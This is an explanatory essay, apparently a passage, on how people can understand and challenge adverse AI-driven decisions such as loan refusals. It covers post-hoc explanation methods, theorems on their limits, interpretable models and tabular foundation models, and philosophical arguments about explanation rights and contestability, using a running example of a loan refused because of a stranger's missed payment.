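# Explaining and contesting AI decisions when the model cannot be interpreted

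## AI decisions, explanations and challenges: the basic ideas

Banks, employers, insurers and public agencies use AI models to help decide who gets a loan, an interview, medical cover or a benefit. The organisation that uses such a model is its deployer, and a decision that goes against the person concerned is an adverse decision. People who receive an adverse decision often want to know why, and some want to challenge it. But many of the models are so complicated that nobody, including their developers, can say how a particular input led to a particular output. In response, computer scientists have developed methods that construct an explanation afterwards, and legislators have created rights to an explanation and to a challenge. A person can sometimes prove a decision wrong without understanding the model at all, so we need to test the assumption, made in much of the writing on the subject,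 that the explanation is what makes the challenge possible.

### How a file becomes a refusal

A lender wants to know whether an applicant will repay a loan, but cannot observe this in advance. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) describes the usual approach. The lender gathers features, which are single items of data about a person, such as age, salary or the share of available credit already in use. A model trained on data about earlier borrowers turns the features into a score, here an estimated probability of repayment. The lender then makes a decision by comparing the score with a threshold, approving applicants who score above it and refusing the rest.

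The running example is an invented loan application. A model estimates the applicant's chance of repaying at 0.73. The bank's threshold is 0.80, so it refuses the loan, and the applicant receives only a letter of refusal. But the applicant's file includes a missed payment that belongs to another person with the same name. Without that entry, the same model would give a score of 0.82, so under the bank's own rules the applicant should have received the loan.

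If the model's estimates are accurate, about 73 of every 100 applicants with a score of 0.73 would repay, so the score is not a finding that a particular applicant will default. The bank rejects all 100 because it has decided how much risk of a bad loan it will accept. Freiesleben and colleagues treat setting that level as an ethical choice for the decision maker. A bank with a threshold of 0.70 would have made the loan even with the wrong entry. The threshold is a policy that people chose, and the bank can state it without interpreting the model.

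The mistake in the example is not in the model either. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) argue in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* that problems with a decision often start outside the model, in the purpose for which an organisation uses it, in poor assumptions, or in what the people around it do.

Not every system compares a score with a threshold. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, include language models that write an assessment or a recommendation as text, and these may give no number. In many organisations, a person makes the final decision after seeing the model's output. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that this complicates any challenge, since an official can misuse a good prediction or make up for a bad one.

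### Why a model's internals do not read as reasons

In older AI programs, people wrote the rules. Walmsley (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency*, contrasts these with machine learning, where people supply the data and the computer works out the rules, then revises them as more data arrives. A competent person with the code of a hand-written program can in principle follow it from input to output. Some learned models can be followed in the same way. Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that "The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, gives the example of a decision tree for credit scoring, a branching series of tests on income, employment and credit history that a clerk could follow step by step.

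A large neural network consists of weights, which are numbers that training adjusts until the network's outputs are right on past data. The leading language and multimodal models have hundreds of billions or even trillions of these parameters, according to *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026). An applicant's missed payment enters a network as one number among others, and each layer mixes it with the rest. There is usually no single weight that stands for "missed payments count against an applicant", so even someone with full access to the weights may be unable to trace what caused an output.

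Tracing all the arithmetic would show how 0.73 came about, but not whether one missed payment should weigh so much. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) adopts from earlier work a distinction between describing how a decision arose and giving reasons that make it acceptable. An applicant who wants to contest the decision needs both.

### Four causes of opacity

AI decisions can be opaque for reasons other than complexity. Cobbe and colleagues, extending a classification by Jenna Burrell, also list deliberate concealment, people's lack of technical knowledge, and "unwitting opacity", where nobody thought to keep the relevant records. Distinguishing these causes is useful because a remedy for one may not help with another.

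A model's complexity is partly the deployer's choice. Cofone and Strandburg stress that the deployer picks the type of model, and that a more explainable one often performs only slightly worse. They also stress that a deployer can disclose a system's objectives and training data even when nobody can follow its calculations. Douglas sees a harder trade-off, since more complex models tend to be more accurate, and concludes that the law should allow fully automated decisions only when the model is interpretable. On either view, an organisation that chose a model has a weak excuse if it says the model is too complicated to explain.

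Secrecy can make a simple model as opaque as a complex one. COMPAS, a commercial tool that several US states have used to score a defendant's risk of reoffending, is a statistical model that any trained reviewer could assess if trade-secret protection did not prevent it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) treats it as the clearest case of its type. Deployers also argue that disclosure would let people game the system. Cofone and Strandburg reply that serious gaming requires four conditions. The criteria must be loose stand-ins for what the deployer cares about, people must be able to change the features in question, changing them must be worthwhile, and the change must raise the score without making the person more deserving. The loan applicant's missed payment does not meet the second condition, because nobody can change whether a past payment arrived on time.

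Missing records are discussed less than secrecy and are probably a worse problem. Brandes argues that organisations usually keep the inputs to a decision and the outcome, but less often record which rule somebody applied, on whose authority and with what limits. Brandes examined 25 statements of reasons that online platforms had filed in a European Union database after restricting content, and 18 had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. The sample is tiny, a language model did the coding with Brandes checking it, and the findings may not apply to lenders. Still, it is hard to dispute that a court can order a company to disclose a secret but not to produce a log that nobody kept.

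The remaining cause is the recipient's lack of expertise. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) ties opacity to users as well as systems, since a table of coefficients may be clear to a statistician but useless to the person refused a loan. A large model, though, has so many weights that even people who could understand its workings in principle cannot do so in practice. Sending more material does not necessarily help. Cobbe and colleagues warn that too much information, or the wrong kind, also hides things, and they doubt that the public should have to evaluate models it often has little choice but to submit to.

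In the loan example, the obstacle for the applicant is one line in a file that the bank has not shown them, and this would be true however complex the network was.

### Explanations produced afterwards

Most technical research has nonetheless gone into making models easier to understand. When a model is too complex to read, the usual tool is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. The explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it describes what produced that output. Four methods are especially common.

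*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME. To explain a single prediction, LIME makes many altered copies of the person's data, runs the model on each, and fits a simple model to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. In the paper's example, a model predicts flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

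SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method, starts from the model's average prediction and divides the difference between that average and this person's score among the features. A feature's effect can depend on which other features are already included, so SHAP averages that effect over every order in which the features could be added. SHAP and LIME are both feature attribution methods, meaning that they give each feature a number for its share in the output.

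The team that developed LIME proposed anchors in 2018. An anchor is a rule that gives a short set of conditions under which similar cases almost always get the same decision, whatever their other features. For the loan, the rule might be that a recent missed payment together with a short credit history nearly always leads to refusal.

A counterfactual explanation states which changes to the input would have changed the decision, for instance that the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant's income had been $5,000 higher. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed this approach, which does not require examining the inside of the model. One refusal has many true counterfactuals. A higher income might have raised the applicant's score above 0.80, and so might a file without the missed payment. If the bank sends only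 one of these explanations, it is choosing what the applicant learns about the decision.

These methods test how the output responds to changes in the input. Ribeiro and colleagues conceded that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is a full description of the model, and mathematicians have since worked out some of the limits. A what-if query uses the same kind of access, but the person affected chooses the inputs and sees how the same model responds. Freiesleben and colleagues want people to be able to make such queries for a limited set of inputs. Our applicant would need only one query, with the missed payment removed from the file, but would first have to know that the file recorded it.

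### Justification, recourse and contestation

Whether an explanation is good depends on what the person wants to do with it, and Huang and Grote give the clearest account of these purposes. Justification concerns the system as a whole, and whether the deployer can defend using it on everyone it assesses. Developers and deployers must supply the evidence, which is the model's track record and its fairness across groups, because ordinary applicants cannot audit a model. The bank in the example might easily meet this standard, but even if its model were accurate and lawful, the refusal would still be wrong.

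Recourse means changing one's own circumstances to get a better decision next time. It assumes that the decision was sound and that the deployer's advice is honest. Counterfactual explanations suit recourse well if they name things a person can change. A rejected job applicant can look for another internship but cannot become three years younger. Recourse would be perverse for the loan applicant, who could have to save for an extra year to make up for a stranger's missed payment.

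Contestation means arguing that a decision was wrong and that the deployer should reverse it. The relationship is now adversarial, because the deployer may not want its errors found. The useful facts also differ, and often concern things a person cannot change, such as race or age, or things the deployer has recorded wrongly. Huang and Grote imagine a woman called Aisha whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. A counterfactual would alert Aisha to the error only if it happened to include that ratio. It is much simpler for the bank to show her the record, correct it and run the application again. Huang and Grote say this check guarantees the discovery of any input error. That seems too optimistic, since people overlook mistakes even in data they entered themselves, but the check is surely more reliable than hoping for the right counterfactual.

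A person can have grounds to challenge a decision even if their record is correct, because equally accurate models can disagree about the same person. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. If half of the equally accurate models the bank could have trained would approve an applicant, a refusal depends a good deal on which model the bank happened to train.

### The contestability package

Walmsley suggests that when nobody can explain how a system works internally, people should at least be able to challenge its outputs. A deployer can make this possible with a contestability package of three parts, none of which needs access to the model's internals. A role statement explains in plain language what the AI system did in a decision and what people did. Record access is the right to see the inputs, outputs, versions and logs behind the decision. Re-evaluation is a second decision on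 the same case by someone or something not bound by the first. European Union law already contains parts of this package, including a right in some cases to an explanation of the AI system's role.

The loan applicant would learn from a role statement that a score below 0.80 led to the refusal, and whether any employee looked at the file. Record access would also show the stranger's missed payment, which the role statement would not. Once the applicant had found this error, re-evaluation could lead to an approval, although a second reviewer working from the same uncorrected file might well refuse again.

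This case is easy because the error is in one line that the applicant would recognise on sight. A model can also give far too much weight to a correct fact, or treat a group of people badly in a way that shows up only across thousands of files. The question is which errors each part of the package can expose, and which stay hidden until somebody can interpret the model.

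## Mathematical results on what an explanation can reveal about a model

A post-hoc explanation reduces a model that may have millions of weights to a few numbers or a short rule. Many different models could produce the same explanation, so someone who sees only the explanation cannot tell which model made the decision. How much this matters depends on how complicated the model could be and what else that person knows about it.

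### A SHAP explanation worked out by hand

For a tiny model, SHAP's average over every order of the features can be written out in a few lines. Suppose a lender's model uses only two features, whether an applicant's income is high enough and whether the payment record is clean, each coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The model outputs 1 (approve) if both features are 1, and 0 (refuse) otherwise. The applicant from the running example earns enough but has a stranger's missed payment on file, so the input is (1, 0) and the model outputs 0.

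Let v(J) be the model's average output when the features in a set J keep the applicant's values and the others vary at random. The random values come from a baseline, a comparison population that whoever computes the explanation has to choose. With d features in total, the attribution for feature j, in a widely used form of SHAP, is

Φⱼ = Σ [ |J|! (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(J ∪ {j}) − v(J) ]

The sum runs over every set J that leaves out feature j, and |J| is the number of features in J. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in J come before j. With two features, this share is always 1/2. The second bracket is the change in the average output when feature j is added to J.

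Take a uniform baseline, in which all four combinations of values are equally common. The model approves one combination in four, so with nothing fixed the average output is 0.25. With income fixed at 1 it approves half the time, which gives 0.5. With the payment record fixed at 0 it never approves, whatever the income, so the average is 0. The attributions are then:

- Income: ½ (0.5 − 0.25) + ½ (0 − 0) = 0.125
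- Payment record: ½ (0 − 0.25) + ½ (0 − 0.5) = −0.375

They add up to −0.25, which is the gap between this applicant's output of 0 and the average of 0.25.

The payment record, which contains the mistake, gets the negative value. But an applicant who really had missed a payment would get exactly the same values, because SHAP describes how the model used the file, whether or not the file is accurate. The positive value for income is easier to misread, because this applicant's output would also have been 0 with a low income. Income gets a positive value because a high income would help people in the baseline who have a clean record. The values also depend on the choice of baseline. If 90% of the baseline had a clean record and incomes were still evenly split, the same model and applicant would give 0.225 for income and −0.675 for the payment record.

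This model is small enough that someone who knew the lender used two yes-or-no features could reconstruct the whole rule from the explanation. There are only four possible files, and among all models with outputs between 0 and 1, only this one gives the applicant an output of 0 with attributions of 0.125 and −0.375. When a feature can take thousands of values, as income in dollars does, a few attributions reveal far less about the model.

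### When an explanation narrows down the model

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a general test. The test starts with every model the recipient considers possible, for instance all decision trees. The prediction leaves only the trees that give this person this output. The explanation may rule out more, leaving only those that would also produce the same explanation. The test then takes a random sample of other people and lists the patterns of outputs they could receive from the trees that fit the prediction. The explanation is informative if, with some probability above zero, it removes at least one pattern from that list. If every pattern is still possible on practically every sample, the recipient has learned nothing from the explanation about how the model treats anyone else.

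An explanation can exclude some candidate models and still be worthless, so a test of its value must require more than that. Günther and colleagues give the example of a decision tree's gradient, the slope of its output as the inputs change. The output is flat except where it jumps from one value to another, so the gradient is almost always zero. A recipient who learns that the gradient is zero can rule out trees that jump at exactly this person's input values. Trees that jump very close to those values remain, and they can treat other people in all the same ways as the excluded trees.

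Two models can give a person the same output and the same gradient explanation but respond differently when that person's features change. Suppose the models f(x) = x and g(x) = x − 5x² each use one feature, x, and approve people whose output is above 0. At x = 0, both models output 0 and have a slope of 1. At x = 0.5, f outputs 0.5 and g outputs −0.75. If a person at 0 took the slope as advice to increase x and moved to 0.5, f would approve them and g would refuse them.

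The recipient can use the same explanation if the lender also guarantees that the model is smooth, meaning that its slope changes only gradually. Suppose the slope never changes by more than 1 for each unit of x. Then the output at 0.5 must lie between 0.375 and 0.625, which rules out g, whose slope changes ten times as fast.

Günther and colleagues prove results of this kind for four types of explanation, all on tabular data.

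| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, or any polynomial | slopes have a limit and cannot change too fast, or the polynomial has limited degree and coefficients |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth, or a sum of such trees with one for each feature | the tree has limited depth |
| Anchor | a decision tree of any depth, when the rule has exceptions | the tree has limited depth, or the rule has no exceptions |
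| Counterfactual | a decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function, when the counterfactual is merely some input with the opposite decision | the tree has limited depth, or the counterfactual is the closest input with the opposite decision |

The proofs of the negative results share the idea that, for any finite set of other people and any outputs for them, a rich enough class of models contains one that gives those people those outputs and still produces the explanation. This is possible because the model can be adjusted within a region too small to include any of them. For gradients, a small bend around the input values of the person whose decision is being explained is enough. Even a model that stays very close to a straight line everywhere can have small wiggles that make its gradient arbitrary.

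SHAP's failure is more surprising because it uses the model's behaviour far from the person. Its values at a point depend only on the average output and on inputs that share at least one feature value with that person, and a deep enough tree can fit everyone else in the sample using narrow regions that avoid all such inputs. The result holds even for additive models, which sum a separate function of each feature and for which SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly. If the income function can jump anywhere, the exact contribution of an income of $41,200 doesn't reveal what $41,300 would contribute. A related failure occurs when features move together. If two features always have equal values in real data, SHAP still evaluates the model on combinations in which they differ. A developer could therefore change the attributions by altering the model's behaviour on those impossible cases,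 without changing any real decision.

How much an anchor reveals depends on whether it allows exceptions. If a recent missed payment with a short credit history *always* led to refusal, the applicant would know the outcome for every file with those features. When the rule holds only "nearly always", the model could still decide either way for any particular person it covers. Counterfactuals have a similar weakness. If a lender could guarantee that no smaller change would have reversed the decision, the applicant would learn that every nearer file also leads to refusal. In practice, according to Günther and colleagues, the software searches for a close alternative and cannot guarantee that it has found the closest one.

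The negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, although for anchors they require that the rules do not overlap. A thousand refused applicants who pooled their explanations therefore could not rule out any pattern of treatment for the next thousand. The results hold even if the deployer is honest and computes everything exactly. Other work shows that a dishonest deployer can also manipulate explanations.

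The applicant in the running example may not need this kind of information. Under the definition, an explanation is informative only if it reveals something about randomly drawn people, and the chance of drawing any one specific file is zero. If a counterfactual happened to state that the bank would have approved the loan without the missed payment, it would count as uninformative because it gives the decision for only one file, the applicant's corrected one, even though the dispute is about that decision.

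### Attributions and guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines what people most want to use an attribution for, which is predicting how the output would change if one feature changed. For example, they may want to know whether a higher income would raise the score, or whether the model reacts to income at all.

Their main theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the person and the baseline average, as 0.125 and −0.375 did above. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the same attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients, which is popular for neural networks,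 adds up the model's slopes along a straight path from a baseline input to the person's input.

With a single feature, a complete attribution is the output minus the average output. It compares a person with the average, but people read it as showing which way the output would move if the feature changed. Let x range evenly from 0 to 1 and consider a person at x = 0. The functions f(x) = x and h(x) = 3x² − x both equal 0 at that point and have an average of 0.5, so both get an attribution of −0.5. Yet a small increase in x raises the output of f and lowers that of h. The earlier function g rises at the same rate as f at x = 0, but its attribution is about +1.17.

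Bilodeau and colleagues prove a limit on what a reader can infer from a complete and linear attribution alone. Suppose the reader must say whether the model's output rises or falls as a feature increases. The reader's score is the probability of a right answer on the least favourable rising model plus the probability of a right answer on the least favourable falling model. Tossing a coin scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, always answering "rises" scores 1 + 0 = 1, and no way of reading the attribution can score above 1. The same limit applies to telling a model that ignores a feature from one that reacts to it. The limit holds because, for any local behaviour and any attribution, there is a model that has both, since its output far from the person being assessed can be adjusted to produce that attribution.

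The theorem requires that the feature can vary around the person's value, that the baseline includes values further away, and that the class of possible models contains functions made of a few straight pieces. Neural networks of reasonable size easily meet the last condition, but linear models do not, and for them the usual attribution methods do recover the model's behaviour.

To address the objection that bad cases might be rare, Bilodeau and colleagues studied a simple family of one-feature models, axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a bell curve. They showed that under mild conditions the sign of a complete and linear attribution disagrees with that of the true slope between a quarter and a half of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, one of which concerns credit approval. For a sample of cases, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range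 and checked whether the attributions predicted how the output changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat chance on images. The experiments are probably more worrying for a lender than the theorem, because they used ordinary small networks that nobody had designed to defeat the explanations.

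Their alternative is unglamorous. If the question is how the model responds to a change, make the change and run the model again. Suppose the output can change by at most L for each unit of a feature, and someone wants to know whether it moves by more than ε when the feature varies by up to δ. Trying n random values never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with probability of at least

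1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, a 5% change in the input and a 1% change in the output, each trial misses with probability 0.6 at worst, so five trials find the effect about 92% of the time. The number of evaluations needed rises steeply if several features may vary together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 evaluations. A bank can run that many overnight, but this is impractical for an applicant who has to ask the bank for each one. The running example needs only a single what-if query, and its answer for that file is exact without any assumption about smoothness.

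### What the theorems leave open

The theorems concern the conclusions about other inputs that people draw from explanations, not whether the explanations themselves are correct. SHAP values correctly describe certain averages, and a gradient correctly describes the effect of vanishingly small changes. Most of the theorems cover either the least favourable model in a class or the class as a whole. A lender's actual model is one member of the class, trained on real data, and may be much better behaved than the worst member. Günther and colleagues also count only what a recipient can exclude with certainty, and they leave to future research whether someone who accepts very probable conclusions might learn more.

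The positive results need the same caution. Being "informative" is a weak requirement, which Günther and colleagues call necessary but by no means sufficient. A tree of depth K can have up to 2ᴷ end points, and the proof that SHAP is informative for such trees relies on a sample large enough to use up all of them. That means eight people at depth 3 and more than a million at depth 20. An explanation that rules out some pattern of treatment among a million people would not obviously help any one of them.

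The results show that an explanation needs to come with a statement about the model. A lender could say how deep its decision tree is, or guarantee a limit on how much the score can change for each $100 of income. A deployer can sometimes supply such facts about a model's design even for a network that nobody can interpret, if it trained the network with a limit on how sharply the output can change. Lenders do not usually send these statements to the people they refuse, so an applicant who gets only a list of attributions cannot tell whether such a list is meaningful for that class of model.

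### The case for models that people can read

If explanations become reliable only when the model is simple, organisations could use a simple model and show people the model itself. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, was arguing for this before either set of theorems appeared. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) recommends inherently interpretable models, whose form lets a person follow how they reach an output. These include short lists of rules, points systems and additive models.

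A perfectly faithful explanation would make the black box unnecessary. Any other explanation is wrong in some cases, and the recipient cannot tell whether theirs is one of them. An explanation can also match the model's outputs while using different factors. Rudin points to ProPublica, which approximated the COMPAS risk scores with a linear model that included race and then accused COMPAS of depending on race. The approximation could not show whether COMPAS used race or relied on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

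Rudin's more controversial claim is empirical. She calls it a myth that accuracy necessarily requires opacity, at least for data made up of meaningful features such as income or prior arrests. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but on data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules had similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Much of its appeal is that a reader can object to it after a single reading, for instance because it treats young men differently from young women. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that asked entrants to build a black box for predicting default and then explain it. Rudin's team entered an additive model instead, which won a prize. Rudin reports no difference in performance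 between interpretable models and explained black boxes on the competition's data.

Rudin also gives a reason to expect such results. Finite data usually leave many models almost equally accurate, and a large and varied set of good models probably includes a simple one. Predictive multiplicity makes individual decisions look arbitrary, but it also gives the bank more freedom to choose a model it can show people.

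In the running example, a shorter list of inputs would also mean fewer forms with errors. If clerks enter each item wrongly 1% of the time, and the errors are independent, about 73% of forms with 130 items will contain at least one error. With three items, about 3% will, and the person concerned can check all three.

Accuracy matters to applicants too, because a model that better separates good risks from bad ones can turn away fewer people who would have repaid, without increasing the lender's losses. The main question is therefore how much accuracy an interpretable model gives up, and there is much better evidence on this now than in 2018. Most studies report the AUC, which for loans is the probability that the model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random person who repaid. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

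On ordinary tabular data, Rudin's claim has held up well against the strongest models of its time. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) compared methods on 24 real datasets from fields such as credit and health. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model that also includes some pairs of features, had an average AUC of 0.9080, compared with 0.9094 and 0.9079 for two leading black-box methods that combine large numbers of decision trees. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier comparison of additive models as strong evidence against the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. In its own tests of 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, no method was consistently best for yes-or-no predictions, so a lender would have to try several. The methods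 that search for the smallest model also took much longer to train.

In Krishnamoorthy's tests, an EBM had about 2,300 table entries on average. An auditor would have to inspect all of them, but an applicant needs only the entries that match their own file, which add up exactly to their score. Models with about 130 to 140 components, which a person could read in an afternoon and grasp as a whole, performed only slightly worse on these datasets, at around 0.90, roughly one point below the EBM.

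Tabular foundation models pose the harder challenge. They are large networks trained in advance on huge numbers of tables, most of them synthetic. A lender supplies its past cases as context, and the network predicts new ones without further training. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), the technical report on one such model, these networks displaced tree-based methods within a year as the strongest predictors on standard small and medium-sized benchmarks. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 methods on 14 loan datasets. TabPFN-3 came first with an average AUC of 0.764, against 0.750 for the best tree-based method. This means that, in every thousand pairs of one defaulter and one non-defaulter, it ranked about 14 more pairs correctly.

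TabPFN-3 had a larger lead over logistic regression, the traditional interpretable choice and the standard model behind many scorecards. In a separate experiment on six of the datasets, which Baesens and colleagues thinned until 15% of borrowers defaulted, TabPFN-3 scored 0.783 and logistic regression 0.716. That gap is substantial, but logistic regression is a weak representative of interpretable models, and the study did not include an EBM. If an EBM performs as well as tree-based methods on loans, as it did in Krishnamoorthy's mix of datasets, it would trail TabPFN-3 by closer to one or two points than seven, though this is a guess until someone runs the comparison. TabPFN-3 also underestimated the average default rate in all 14 datasets, by 1.4 percentage points on average, whereas logistic regression was almost exactly right. Recalibration can correct this, but a lender that compares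 raw scores with a fixed threshold would need to know about it.

These new models are at least as opaque as the ones Rudin criticised. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026), which claims to be the first study of their inner workings, finds signs of structured computation but says that current understanding of how they reach a prediction is very limited. Researchers are also trying to make them interpretable by design. For example, *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) draws on the idea of justifying a prediction by pointing to similar past cases, as doctors and lawyers often do.

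Rudin proposed two rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter rule would ban a black box wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A lender could now try to avoid the ban by citing those 14 pairs in a thousand. The weaker rule would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. The new evidence undermines this rule less, because the rule would force lenders to publish the missing comparison. Rudin concedes that interpretable models take more expertise and computing time to build, and that companies that sell secret scores would lose money.

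A readable model would most help people contest mistakes in its scoring rules, which their files cannot show. If the model deducts more points for one missed payment than it can add for ten years of prompt payment, the applicant can see that and argue that it is unreasonable. If a stranger's missed payment were in the applicant's file by mistake, the applicant could see exactly how many points the model deducted for it, but would still need the bank's records to show that it belonged to someone else.

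## Arguments about what evidence justifies reversing a decision

Even if people could read the scoring rule, the bank would not have to change its decision. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about what evidence would oblige the bank to change it, and about whether a person needs an explanation to challenge a decision.

### Does a challenge need an explanation?

Vredenburgh (2022) makes an influential case in *The Right to Explanation* that people have a moral right to an explanation. One example is a model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to score its teachers. The scores were used in firing decisions, and the teachers who lost their jobs could not find anyone to explain why. Vredenburgh treats a right as a limit on what decision makers may do. A right must protect an important and widely shared interest that is under threat, do so better than the alternatives, and not impose too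 great a burden. The interest here is "informed self-advocacy", which covers having a say in the rules, planning one's life around them, and holding decision makers to account for mistakes. This interest matters most where an institution has power over people who cannot realistically avoid it.

Vredenburgh would require decision makers to explain their rules and the reasons for them, and to give population-level causal explanations, with free expert help for people using them. This is less than the word "explanation" may suggest, because a lender could probably do much of it without working out how a neural network produced any individual score.

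Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases people have no right to an explanation, even of a specific bureaucratic decision. Taylor (2024), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, argues that the explanations people want are difficult or impossible to extract from automated systems, and would judge the systems by their outcomes instead. Huang and Grote object that such alternatives give the individual no role. In the running example, a good overall record would not correct the refusal.

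Even a clear explanation may not reveal whether a decision was right. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, distinguish models that people cannot understand from models that people can understand but have no intuitions about. Suppose a lender marked down people who apply late at night because they default more often. The rule is clear, but most of us would not know whether it was reasonable. Selbst and Barocas argue that people usually judge a disclosed rule by intuition without noticing. This works for rules that are obviously good or bad but fails for strange ones, and much of the value of machine learning comes from finding patterns that nobody would have guessed. They recommend that developers document how they built a model, including the options they rejected and the constraints they worked under.

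As an alternative to explanation, Walmsley tentatively proposes letting people challenge outputs that nobody can explain, but does not specify what evidence a challenger would need. In one proposed mechanism, developers would use successful challenges as error signals in training, much as a music service learns from the songs that listeners dislike. This mechanism is weak because it might improve later decisions but would do nothing for the person who complained.

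Walmsley raises the objection that all this holds machines to a higher standard than people, who are not transparent either. Vredenburgh's argument avoids the problem because it applies to any powerful institution, including a bureaucracy with no computers. Jongepier and Keymolen (2022), in *Explanation and Agency*, likewise start from a general right to an explanation whenever others make choices that significantly affect us and that we do not understand. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, defends treating algorithms differently. A lawyer can cross-examine a human official but not an algorithm, so the algorithm has to be tested instead, and the test can be exact because the output is a number, such as a score of 0.73 against a threshold of 0.80. This seems the stronger reply, because a bank can remove a missed payment from the file and rerun its model in seconds, while a loan officer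 who has seen the payment cannot forget it and decide again.

### Four levels of error

Freiesleben and colleagues set out in detail what a challenger would have to show. They hold decision makers to their own standards, because most disputes end in negotiation and never reach a court. For a lender, this means the aim of lending to people who will repay and the level of risk that the lender has chosen to accept. They distinguish four claims that an applicant might make, from strongest to weakest:

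- **Normative contestability:** the bank refused someone who would in fact have repaid.
- **Epistemic contestability:** the applicant's true features put the probability of repayment above 0.80, and the bank refused anyway.
- **Somewhere contestability:** the model gives the wrong decision for some file close to the applicant's.
- **Somewhere inaccuracy:** the model's estimate is wrong for some file close to the applicant's, whether or not this changes any decision.

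Only the top two kinds of evidence justify a reversal. Nearly every model makes some mistakes, so a decision can still be correct even if the model got a similar case wrong.

The top two levels also differ widely. Most applicants with a true repayment probability of 0.73 would repay, but at the bank's threshold it is epistemically correct to refuse all of them. Nobody can prove in advance that they will repay, so most disputes have to be about the second level.

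### Why a surprising explanation is not enough

An absurd explanation does not show that a decision was wrong, though an applicant who receives one may conclude that it was. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on a standard German credit dataset. The tree refused an applicant who had asked for 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382, although most people would expect a larger loan to be harder to get. The tree was also only 68% accurate on data in which 70% of borrowers were good risks, so labelling every borrower a good risk would have been more accurate. Neither the odd explanation nor the low accuracy shows whether this applicant should have received the loan.

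A simple example of theirs shows why. Each applicant has one feature, x, between 0 and 1, and the true probability of repayment equals x. With a threshold of 0.5, the lender should approve everyone whose x is above 0.5. But its model wrongly assigns a score of 2x when x is below 0.5 and 2 − 2x otherwise, so the score peaks at x = 0.5 and then falls. The lender therefore approves everyone between 0.25 and 0.75 and refuses everyone else.

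When two similar applicants get different decisions, the inconsistency proves that one decision is wrong, but not which one. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant at 0.20, who scores 0.40. The counterfactual explanation is that someone at 0.26 would have scored 0.52 and received the loan. The applicant objects that two such similar people should get the same decision. The objection is sound, but the refusal is correct and the approval at 0.26 is the mistake. For an applicant at 0.80, who also scores 0.40, the refusal is wrong. This applicant can make the same objection, because the counterfactual at 0.74 is also 0.06 away and scores 0.52.

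The other methods also fail to show which of this model's decisions are wrong. LIME would report that a higher x lowers the score around both 0.60 and 0.85, with exactly the same slope. That is the wrong direction in both places, but the lender is right to approve everyone around 0.60 and wrong to refuse everyone around 0.85. An anchor might be the rule that the lender always approves people between 0.25 and 0.75. This conflicts with the correct rule that nobody below 0.5 should get a loan, but the approval of someone at 0.55 is still right. A correct rule that covered the applicant's own file would settle the matter, but the applicant could then rely on that rule without the anchor.

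Huang and Grote require less evidence. They distinguish evidence that should trigger a review from evidence that should overturn a decision, and say contestability requires only the first kind. A strange result such as the German one seems a fair reason for someone to look at the file again.

Explanations can do more when the complaint is about a forbidden criterion, because the decision's accuracy then doesn't matter. Huang and Grote argue that if an employer would have interviewed a candidate had the candidate been white, that fact alone may be grounds for demanding a reversal. Other cases need more evidence. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected after a personality test. A counterfactual could show that a better test result would have got Behm an interview, but Behm would still have to show that the illness caused the poor result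 and had little bearing on the work.

### Wrong data

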